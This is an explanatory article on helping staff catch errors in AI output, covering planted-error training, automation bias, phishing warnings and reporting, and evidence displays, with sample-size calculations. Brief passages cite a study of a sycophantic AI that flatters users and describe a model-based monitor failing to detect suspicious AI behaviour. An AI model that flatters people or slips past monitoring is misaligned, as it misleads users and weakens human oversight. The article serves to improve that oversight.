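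Two later studies of professionals had better results. One tested cytologists, who screen cell samples for cervical cancer, and the other tested newly trained airport screeners. Chen and Howe report that in both studies, bursts improved sensitivity and made people more willing to report a target. The airport screeners looked at five sets of bags, of which only the fourth contained many weapons. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* says their improved sensitivity "carried over" to the last set. The improvement may not have lasted long, because Chen and Howe say the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

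Becker and colleagues tested whether scattering the extra targets works as well as bunching them. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Some students also got a burst of 50 displays with feedback, half of them containing a T. Others got 50 planted Ts scattered at random among the ordinary displays. Both methods increased detection of the other Ts, and their effects did not differ significantly. False alarms did not rise significantly, but they were so rare that a small rise would have been hard to detect.

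Their second experiment is more important for employers. The students now looked for Ts and Os, and the researchers varied the proportion of each among the planted letters. When all the planted letters were the same, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. They also got better at finding a letter that made up only 20% of those planted, though they improved less than when it made up all of them.

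Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. Detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6% with planting, and students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers had planted most often. They did not look at more items before giving up. An employer that planted only swapped digits might train staff to look at the digits first without making them any more likely to notice a wrong supplier.

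### Operators who saw the automation fail

Experiments with a simulated spacecraft are closer to checking AI output than experiments with letters on a screen, because participants get advice from a machine and can check it against a source. An automated aid monitors the life-support system, raises an alarm when something breaks and suggests a diagnosis. Participants can compare the diagnosis with readings such as tank levels and gas flows, but have to click to see each one.

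Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students on this system and analysed the results of 23. They warned every student that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during training. In the test afterwards, it correctly reported nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. When it missed another fault later, 22% of the warned-only students failed to notice, compared with 18% of the others, probably because the warned-only students had learned from the first miss.

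At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Having seen the aid miss faults in training made no difference. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, described by Bahner and colleagues, students who had been given wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful for faults the aid had not reported. If the same holds for AI summaries, planting false statements won't teach staff to notice what a summary leaves out.

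Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, tested wrong diagnoses on a larger group of 88 students, who had all spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 4.5% of these students followed it, compared with 20.4% of those who had not yet seen it fail. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 2 to 29 percentage points, so the benefit is probably real but could be modest. Whether the aid had given 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference. The experiment took place in a single session of two hours or less, so it did not test whether the benefit lasts into the following month.

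Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice had looked at all the readings they needed to tell that it was wrong. Afterwards, four of the five seemed not to have taken in what they had seen. An employer that logs whether staff opened the source document will therefore overestimate how well they checked it.

These results look much better than those of Peters and Scharlau, whose participants became no better at rejecting wrong advice after a run of it. This is probably because the spacecraft students had independent readings and knew how to use them, while people sorting shapes had only the shape in front of them. If so, planted errors will help most where staff can look up the right answer. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. That conclusion is consistent with training reducing the bias, since Reichenbach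 and colleagues found two people who followed the wrong advice even in the more successful group.

### Who should get feedback, and on what

Phishing programmes usually teach only the people who click, but Ho and colleagues found that avoiding one simulated email did not strongly predict what someone would do with later ones. In the records in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, people who had passed one email made about three quarters of the clicks on the next. Employers should therefore plant errors for all their checkers and give them feedback whether or not they catch the errors.

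People who catch a planted error also need to be told it was planted, so that they don't spend time pursuing it. Feedback after a miss probably matters more. In a fourth experiment by Becker and colleagues, with 81 students, planting letters improved detection of the letter planted more often, even without feedback. For the letter planted less often, only students who got feedback seemed to improve. That result is weak, because it is significant only on a one-tailed test, which ignores the possibility that planting made people worse. It is plausible, though, because students without feedback missed about 30% of the planted letters and never learned that those letters had been there.

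Staff also need to hear when they wrongly flag good outputs, or they may start flagging more of them. But confirming every correct approval could backfire, because feedback on every item seems to strengthen the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues suggest that bursts work because people get feedback only during them, and so use them to judge how common targets are. A sensible compromise is to give feedback only on planted errors and false alarms.

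### Which errors to plant, and how many

The employer should plant every type of error it wants caught, including omissions, and should change them when the model changes. Wolfe and colleagues found that decoys of the wrong kind don't help, even when they are frequent. According to Chen and Howe, people found a rare tool more often when another tool was common, but a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a rare gun.

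How many errors to plant depends on what they are for. After the researchers added targets, they appeared in 25% of the displays in Becker and colleagues' first laboratory experiment and 40% in the second. If 20 of 1,000 AI outputs are wrong, an employer would have to plant about 307 more errors to reach 25%, which few could manage. Reaching 10% would take 89. If planting those 89 cut misses from 31% to 19%, as more frequent targets did in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, staff would catch two or three more of the 20 real errors but have 9% more outputs to check. The extra checking might be worthwhile for large payments but not for meeting notes.

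Planting one error a month, the rate of many phishing programmes, would hardly change how common errors seem to someone who checks hundreds of outputs. It could still work as a reminder, and the phishing trials suggest that the effect of a reminder lasts for weeks. Spreading the errors out makes more sense than bunching them, because the effect of a burst at the start of the morning could wear off well before midday.

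### Scores and penalties

Planted errors also produce a score for each checker, which managers will be tempted to use. The score depends heavily on luck when there are few planted errors. Suppose a checker catches 88% of planted errors on average, sees 25 of them a month, and has to retrain if she catches fewer than 80%. She will fall below that threshold in about 7% of months through bad luck alone. Over a year, she has a nearly 60% chance of falling below it at least once.

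Airports may have good reason to accept false alerts of this kind, since a missed bomb is a catastrophe. Most employers would do better to show people their own results and give managers only team totals, unless someone's score stays low for a long time. This would also avoid the anxiety and concealment that penalties may cause. Staff should know before the programme starts what the employer records, who can see it and how long the employer keeps it.

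### Deception, lost time and spotting the plants

An employer can answer most of the objection from some staff that planting errors is a trick by telling them that it plants errors, roughly how many and why, and keeping only the timing secret. Chen and Howe did this because professional radiologists could not have been deceived for long. Their participants searched noisy images for a letter and, in a second experiment, for blurred discs that represented tumours. In one arrangement, two people checked every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, only one person made the first check of each image, and participants spent the time saved checking images with planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

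The planting had an effect even though it was done openly. In the first experiment, the odds were about nine to one that people detected more targets with planting, but also six to one that they raised more false alarms. The evidence that they became better at telling targets from other images was weak, and the second experiment found no convincing evidence of this either. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. But they were holding planting to a demanding standard by comparing it with a second checker. Most AI output gets one checker at most, and their results don't show that planting would be useless there. Each arrangement also had only 13 or 14 initial observers, so chance could have had a large effect on the results.

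Deceiving staff further, by falsely telling them they missed errors, might also work. Schwark and colleagues told people they had missed targets that did not exist, and those people then detected more real targets, according to Caruso and colleagues. An employer that did this would be lying to staff about their work and would probably lose their trust once anyone noticed.

Planting errors adds more checking time than the extra outputs alone would. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target when they knew about the planted ones, compared with 13.5 seconds otherwise. Some of the extra time is the more careful checking that the employer wants, but people also spend it on every good output. A team that is already behind will go back to skimming unless it has fewer outputs to check.

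The most serious objection is that staff may learn to spot the planted errors. An ethnographic study by Bassetti, cited by Riz à Porta and colleagues, reported that screeners recognise some TIP images because they look artificial. A checker could recognise planted payment records the same way if they always had round amounts or an odd timestamp. Employers can reduce this risk by reusing real errors, and by occasionally asking staff to guess which outputs were planted and replacing the ones they identify too easily. The better safeguard is to have someone recheck a random sample of finished work for real errors that staff missed. If staff catch 90% of planted errors but only 50% of real ones, either the planted errors are too easy or staff have learned to recognise them.

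### Testing whether the programme works

A fair test needs a randomly chosen comparison group that does the same work without the programme. This group should not get planted errors during the training period, even without feedback, because Becker and colleagues found that planted targets can improve detection on their own. If checkers sit together and talk, the employer should randomly assign whole teams so that trained staff don't pass on what they have learned to the comparison group.

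At the end, both groups check the same set of outputs in their ordinary queue. The set should contain planted errors of known difficulty and verified good outputs, so that the employer can count false alarms as well as misses. To compare scores before and after training, the employer needs two sets, and half of each group should start with each set in case one is easier.

A test in the first week will overstate the programme's effect. Six months after their tutorial, staff at the German surveying office no longer did significantly better than before it, so a retest at six months is a reasonable standard for durable oversight. The retest should include types of error that the employer has never planted, because the laboratory results suggest that training is most likely to fail on those. If the employer keeps planting errors until the retest, it learns whether the running programme works.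 To find out what staff have retained, it has to stop planting errors for some of them well before the retest.

### How many checks a test needs

Small improvements take a very large test to detect. Suppose staff without the programme miss 15.0% of errors and staff with it miss 13.3%, a gain of the size seen at UC San Diego Health. The number of observations needed in each group is approximately

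n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 1.28 gives the test a 90% chance (its power) of detecting a real difference. This works out as

10.5 × (0.1275 + 0.1153) ÷ 0.000289 ≈ 8,800

So each group has to face about 8,800 errors, and the formula assumes that every observation is independent, as if a different person had checked each one. Ten results from one checker carry less information than ten results from ten checkers, because some people are consistently more careful than others. The number of observations has to rise by a factor of

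1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of tests per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. The university phishing records give a rough value for ρ. The gap in click rates between people who had clicked on the previous email and people who had not (20.0% compared with 9.3%) corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11. With ten tests each, the factor is about 2.

| Miss rate without and with the programme | Independent observations per group | People per group, ten tests each |
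|---|---|---|
| 15.0% and 13.3% | about 8,800 | about 1,750 |
| 15.0% and 10.0% | about 910 | about 180 |
| 15.0% and 7.5% | about 370 | about 75 |

However often an employer tests each person, it would need at least 970 people in each group to detect the smallest difference in the table, assuming a correlation of 0.11. Measuring each person's miss rate beforehand and adjusting for it would reduce that number somewhat. Assigning whole teams to groups, rather than individuals, would increase it because people in a team tend to work alike. Few employers have this many checkers, so most can only find out whether a programme has a large effect. They could detect smaller effects by pooling results with other employers that use the same tool.

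False alarms are easier to measure because good outputs are plentiful. Detecting a rise in the false alarm rate from 5% to 8% takes about 1,400 good outputs per group, before allowing for repeated tests.

### Completion rates and falling miss rates

An employer without a comparison group will probably judge its programme by how many people completed it and whether they now miss fewer errors. The completion rate measures only how many staff reached the last screen, and those who finished may already have been more careful than those who didn't.

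A falling miss rate is more persuasive evidence of learning, but the rate can also fall without any learning if the errors get easier or staff become more suspicious. Staff may also have learned to recognise the planted errors specifically, or the people who missed the most may have left the team.

Chance can also make checkers appear to improve after training, especially when an employer retrains only its worst performers. Suppose every checker on a team catches 88% of planted errors in the long run. Those who happen to score below 80% in March will average 88% in April, whether or not anyone retrains them. A manager who sends them on a course in between will see their scores jump and may wrongly credit the course.

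## Changing the work instead of the worker

Training usually brings gains that most employers would struggle to detect, and changing the work can bring larger ones. For example, an employer can mark suspicious items before anyone acts on them, or redesign the screen so that checking takes less effort. The best evidence for such changes comes from email, and applying them to AI output is harder than it looks.

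### Warnings on suspicious emails

*Phishing in Organizations*, the trial in which staff offered a training page did worse, is also the largest trial of email warnings. The company tested banners at the top of its simulated phishing emails. A third of staff saw no banner, a third saw a short warning to be careful because the email "looks suspicious", and a third saw a detailed warning that also gave reasons, such as a sender's address that didn't match the displayed name.

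The company randomly split 14,733 people into 12 groups of almost equal size and gave each kind of banner to four groups. Each column below covers about 4,900 people and 39,300 emails, so the totals are directly comparable.

| | No warning | Short warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 3,964 | 1,427 | 1,289 |
| Click rate | 10.1% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Dangerous actions | 2,994 | 998 | 893 |
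| Rate of dangerous actions | 7.6% | 2.5% | 2.3% |

The short warning cut clicks by 64% and the detailed one by 67%, a fall of six to seven percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the training at UC San Diego Health. The two warnings did not differ significantly, so giving reasons added little. In the company's later trial, a lesson similarly added little to a reminder.

Unlike a course, a warning arrives at the moment of the decision and concerns the email in front of the reader.

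The trial probably overstates how well warnings work, though. The company put a banner on every simulated phishing email, which no real filter could do. If a filter flagged 60% of phishing emails, and the rest fooled people as often as before, the average fall would be about 3.9 points. Flagging about a quarter would be enough to match the hospital's training.

The company also did not put banners on genuine emails that looked suspicious. Lain and colleagues point out that someone who fell for one test may have learned that a banner meant phishing, or even another test. Staff might respond less to a banner that often appeared on real invoices.

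### What a warning on AI output would need

AI errors often lack the surface cues that give phishing emails away, so a warning would have to come from another source, such as a second model that checks the first one's work. Staff will believe the warnings only if they are right often enough, which depends on the base rate of errors. The table assumes a detector that flags 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones.

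| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Wrong outputs flagged | Good outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 50 | 3% |

With 20 errors per 1,000 outputs, three out of four flags are false. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 1.6% of good outputs.

A weak detector can also do harm if staff stop checking whatever it doesn't flag. Suppose they used to catch 10 of the 20 errors, and now check only flagged outputs but check those perfectly. They would catch 16 errors with a detector that flags 80% of them, but only eight with one that flags 40%, which is fewer than they caught without a detector. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking the uncertain parts of a model's answer, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked parts. It adds that uncertainty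 measures based on the consistency of a model's answers fail worst when the model repeats the same false claim every time.

Some signals do seem good enough to use. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an AI fact-checker that judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. They sampled 50 judgements of each sentence and used the level of agreement as a measure of confidence. The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, but only 60.5% of the 280 on which its confidence was lowest. A warning on those 280 sentences, 15% of the total, would be right about 40% of the time and cover nearly half of the fact-checker's mistakes.

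Other signals are nearly useless. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked the model GPT-5-mini 1,886 questions from nine sources and found that its confidence was much the same whether it was right or wrong. On questions about detecting deception, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. An employer should therefore test a signal on its own work before showing it to staff.

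A notice that appears on every output doesn't help people decide which outputs to check. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used an AI system that tended to flatter them. The most explicit banner slightly lowered their opinion of the system's answers (d = −0.14), but the banners had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of 52 people's own ratings, also found fixed disclaimers ineffective. The on-screen reminder that Bo and colleagues tested worked better, perhaps because it included an instruction to verify the answer, not just a warning that it might be wrong.

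People can also read too much into a label. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), participants judged posts, some of which had images labeled as AI-generated. The results were mostly consistent with people relying on the label to judge whether the post's claim was true, even though an image's origin can't establish that.

### Letting one report protect everyone

A warning can also come from colleagues. The company in *Phishing in Organizations* added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious messages. Once someone reports a phishing email, a security team can remove the other copies, so one report can protect many people who would have clicked. More than 21,000 employees had the button, including about 6,300 outside the trial, and they reported 18,476 emails in 15 months.

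About 10% of reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker emailed 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, one of them within five minutes "with high probability". That looks somewhat optimistic, because the 14,733 recipients made between 832 and 2,538 reports, depending on the email, or about 6 to 17 per 100. At those rates, the chance that at least one of 100 employees reports the email is between 43% and 82% within five minutes and at least 80% within half an hour.

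The reports had an average accuracy of 68%, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. These figures seem to include the simulated emails, which made up about 60% of all reports. Of the real emails that staff reported, only about 18% were malicious, and another 33% were spam or newsletters. The company could handle so many false alarms because a second, stricter filter sorted the reports, leaving its IT staff only about 1.5 a day to judge. Reports of AI errors would need similar sorting, which would take much more work if a person had to read a contract to settle each one.

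Lain and colleagues saw no sign of fatigue over the 15 months. But 90% of the people who used the button reported six emails or fewer. From so few reports per person, we can infer almost nothing about whether someone who checks hundreds of AI outputs a week would tire.

Positive feedback seemed to encourage staff to report suspicious emails. The company told a randomly chosen half of staff when they had correctly reported phishing, while the other half heard back only after reporting a harmless email. People who received the positive feedback reported significantly more emails. The comparison was not fully random because Lain and colleagues moved people who had reported only harmless emails out of the feedback group. That seems to have affected only about 80 people, so it probably doesn't explain the result.

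Rozema and Davis checked whether someone reported a simulated phishing email before anyone clicked on it. The safest summary is that this happened about half the time, because their headline figure and detailed results differ. The headline figure is 36% to 55% of the combinations of email template and training group. In the detailed results, a report came first for 53% of the 17 templates that received both clicks and reports. By group, the figure was 67% for untrained staff, 75% after lectures and 29% after lectures with exercises, but these differences were not significant.

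This is roughly what chance would produce, though Rozema and Davis treat it as substantial resilience. Almost as many people reported the email as clicked on it, so if reporting and clicking took equally long, a report would come first about 48% of the time. When a report did come first, the median lead was about 30 minutes, so a security team would have to respond very quickly to prevent every click. A slower response would still protect anyone who had not yet opened the email, but the measure doesn't count this.

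### Which AI errors a report can stop

One worker's report can protect others when many AI errors have the same cause. Suppose a company's assistant answers questions about parental leave from an outdated policy document. Everyone who asks gets the same wrong answer until somebody notices and has the document replaced. Similarly, if a model update made the system misread one supplier's invoices, one report could lead to a fix for everyone who handles them.

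In both phishing trials, between 9% and 10% of recipients reported the average simulated email. If each worker who meets a shared AI error has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 workers will report it. A group can therefore be good at detecting errors that its members usually miss. However, this calculation assumes that workers miss errors independently, so it overestimates the chance of a report if the false answer looks right to everyone.

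By contrast, only the nurse who signs a patient's discharge letter is likely to see a swapped digit in it, so the chance of a report stays at 10%, and her report protects nobody else from that mistake. Reports of many such errors could reveal a pattern, but too late for the patients whose letters contained them.

The employer also has to find the other outputs that share the cause. This is fairly easy with email, because copies of an attack look alike. Lain and colleagues matched similar messages to trace reports from the last five months of the trial to 252 real phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. AI errors with the same cause may look quite different, so an employer would need to record which model version, instructions and source documents produced each output. It would also need to be able to recall outputs that staff had already passed on.

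### Showing the evidence without the verdict

When only one person will see an error, the employer can still make it easier to find. Jain and colleagues tested several ways of helping people check the Gemini sentences. One group worked unaided, and nine others saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. The groups averaged 72 online workers. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident.

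| Share of sentences that people judged correctly | AI fact-checker right | AI fact-checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence, no verdict | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Showing people the evidence significantly improved their accuracy where the fact-checker was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong. When people also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% where it was right but fell significantly where it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments avoided that drop in accuracy but did not help.

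A plausible reason for the difference is that people can simply agree with a verdict but have to decide for themselves what a quotation means. The evidence display's overall advantage was modest, however. People who saw it were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those who worked alone (p = 0.023). If none of the nine displays worked, there would be a nearly one in five chance of at least one producing a result this strong.

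In a later round with the same pool of workers, the evidence display no longer helped significantly, and the display with the verdict, reasoning and confidence score made people less accurate. Accuracy without assistance on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7%. Practice may have made the workers good at finding evidence themselves, but some of the improvement could have come from a change in who took part, since workers weren't randomly assigned to practise.

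Asking several people to judge the same sentence helped more than any display. In another round with the evidence display, individuals judged 75.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, while the majority judgment was correct for 84.5%.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested whether explanations add anything once people have the evidence. They showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two documents they could open on the same screen. Some participants also got an explanation of the verdict, others got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest got neither. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

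| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. People rated the explanations as helpful, but the explanations led them to open less of the evidence. People used more than a third of the wrong verdicts even though the evidence was one click away. Because everyone had access to the evidence, the experiment can't show how much it reduced overreliance.

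Everyone in the experiment by Warren and colleagues saw a verdict, so any harm from the verdict would have affected all three groups equally. These results therefore need not conflict with those of Jain and colleagues, who found that reasoning and a verdict together misled people.

Where the evidence appears may matter more than the explanation. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people followed links to evidence on outside pages. An employer could therefore put the relevant contract clause beside the AI's summary of it instead of linking to a 60-page file.

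### Making people stop and think

Another approach is to make people answer a question before they can accept an output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, and a third had to do both. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

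People who looked for assumptions accepted significantly fewer flawed outputs than people who answered the "what if" question. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment did not show that a compulsory question is better than none. The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. With 45 people in the assumptions group and 60 in the control group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more.

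A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. As published, it implies that looking for assumptions made people less accurate than the control group. But it reverses the whole order of the groups in the raw results, and it makes the tasks with errors look easier, although they were harder in the raw results. An accidental swap of the codes for accurate and inaccurate answers would explain both reversals. If so, the analysis favours the assumptions question.

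Ghosh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which compulsory thinking steps did reduce overreliance, although people found the most effective ones frustrating. Staff preferences are therefore a poor basis for choosing a step. Participants in the newer experiment rated the two questions together as most helpful, yet the combination did not significantly improve their accuracy.

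### Splitting the task into parts

People may find it easier to check a long output in pieces. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide hard questions into an average of about nine smaller ones, answer them, and pass those it was unsure about to a person. The model then combined the answers. Accuracy was higher than when people answered the whole question alone, by 10 percentage points on factual searches, 25 on questions about long texts and 18 on very difficult academic questions. It was unchanged on three sets of questions about deception and about 42 points lower on a set of graduate-level science questions. The study used only 122 questions from eight sources, so each figure is very imprecise.

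The large gain on long texts is also weak evidence about human checking. GPT-5-mini passed only 0.5% of those smaller questions to people, so the gain probably came from the model's own answers.

The failure on deception is more informative. GPT-5-mini was supposed to judge whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously, but it divided up the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and left out the behaviour. An employer could make the same mistake by splitting a contract summary into sentences and having someone check each one. Every sentence might be accurate, and nobody would notice that the summary omitted the termination clause. Someone still has to check whether the whole output serves its purpose.

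Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers. This raised accuracy by 17 points when the model's preferred answer was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by five points, but the change was not significant.

### Time, false alarms and shared mistakes

A redesign can save time by sending only doubtful items to people. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high and used people's majority view for the 280 doubtful sentences. With the evidence display, this combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. But people judged only about 15 sentences an hour. Having five people check each of the 280 sentences would take about 95 hours and prevent about 69 mistakes. That is nearly an hour and a half of work per mistake, which is worthwhile for court filings but far too much for meeting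 notes.

The gain can also be close to zero. When Xu and colleagues combined people and AI in a similar way, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference their study was far too small to detect reliably. The AI was wrong and people were right in only 8.9% of cases, and the confidence scores did not distinguish those cases from the rest.

Lain and colleagues note that people can get used to frequent warnings and respond to them less, but their trial put banners on only eight simulated emails per person in 15 months. In the example with 20 errors per 1,000 outputs, a checker would see 65 flags, 49 of them false. An employer could limit flags to outputs where a mistake would be serious, or raise the level of doubt needed to trigger one, though more errors would then go unflagged.

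Dependence on the same AI is harder to fix. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the questions about their assumptions. If a model misinterprets a task, it may repeat the mistake in the check. Suppose a detector normally flags 80% of errors but can't detect 10 of the 20 errors because it has the same weaknesses as the first model. It would flag 80% of the other 10, or eight, which is again fewer than staff used to catch without it. Quoted evidence partly avoids this problem because the words come from an outside source, but the AI still selects them. That is another reason to have someone recheck a random sample of finished work, including unflagged outputs.

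### What staff still need to learn

These changes work only if staff know what a flag means, that an output without one may still be wrong, and whom to tell when they doubt an output. Much of this takes minutes to explain. The company in *Phishing in Organizations* simply advertised its reporting button in internal news, and 29% of the trial's participants used it at least once. That was enough for group detection, which needs only a few people to report a problem.

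But the people who report errors may not be the ones who see them. Office workers who often used computers reported 22% of the simulated emails they received, compared with 7.6% for staff, such as shop workers, who mainly used one specialised program. If an AI system gives wrong answers only to shop staff, accountants who readily report errors won't see them. Employers should explain reporting first to the groups that report least, and tell them when a report was right. They shouldn't expect much from a general course, since the training at Rozema and Davis's firm covered the reporting button but did not significantly increase its use.

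Staff also need to know that they should report their own mistakes. Among people who fell for a simulated email and saw no training page, only 6% reported it immediately. A better reporting form may help as much as instruction. In 13% of reports about simulated emails, people said they had opened the link or attachment when they had not. Lain and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, but a confusing checkbox could also cause it.

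Judging evidence takes longer to teach. Warren and colleagues removed source names from their documents, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. An employer that puts evidence on the screen should teach staff which sources are authoritative in their work. For example, staff should check a contract summary against the signed contract rather than an email describing it.
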